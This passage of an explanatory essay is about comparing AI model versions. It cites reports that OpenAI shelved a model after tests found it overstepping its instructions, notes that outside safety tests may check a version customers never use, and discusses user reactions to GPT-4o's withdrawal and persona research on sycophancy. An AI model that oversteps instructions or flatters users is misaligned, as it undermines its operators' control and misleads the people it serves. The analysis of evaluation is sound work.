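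The same model had improved in other ways. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said it was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. Total variation distance would count both changes as departures from the old model, but OpenAI objected only to the harmful one. The two may be connected, since a model that keeps trying has more opportunities to overstep its instructions. OpenAI has not published rates for any of these behaviours, so outsiders can't tell how large the differences were.

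Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The AI Security Institute had tested an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI said the public version had stricter safeguards. An outside test of a successor may therefore evaluate a version that customers never use.

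### What users missed about GPT-4o

Users do not see most of these measurements, but they notice when a familiar model disappears. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained publicly that the new model was colder, and some wrote about GPT-4o as if they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI let paying subscribers switch back.

The complaints about the change of tone are evidence that some users care about a model's manner as well as its choices. Decision equivalence would not have been enough for them.

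But the people who complained were a self-selected group. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even 10,000 complaints would have come from fewer than one in 10,000 of them, and users who preferred GPT-5 or noticed no difference had little reason to write. The complainants also knew that the model had changed, which may have led them to look for differences. To avoid both problems, researchers could run a blind test in which they show a random sample of users unlabelled answers from both models to new requests and ask which model wrote each one.

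It is also hard to tell how much of the reaction was to tone alone. A model that praises a user's business plan may seem warmer than one that points out a flaw in it, but the two also give different advice. In the experiments by Maiya and colleagues, the flourishing and loving personas both made models less arrogant, but the flourishing one made them less sycophantic. Someone who moved from a loving model to a flourishing one might call the new model colder when it was mainly less willing to agree. Sorting the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-5 first by advice alone, and then by advice and tone together, would show how much the models differed in each.
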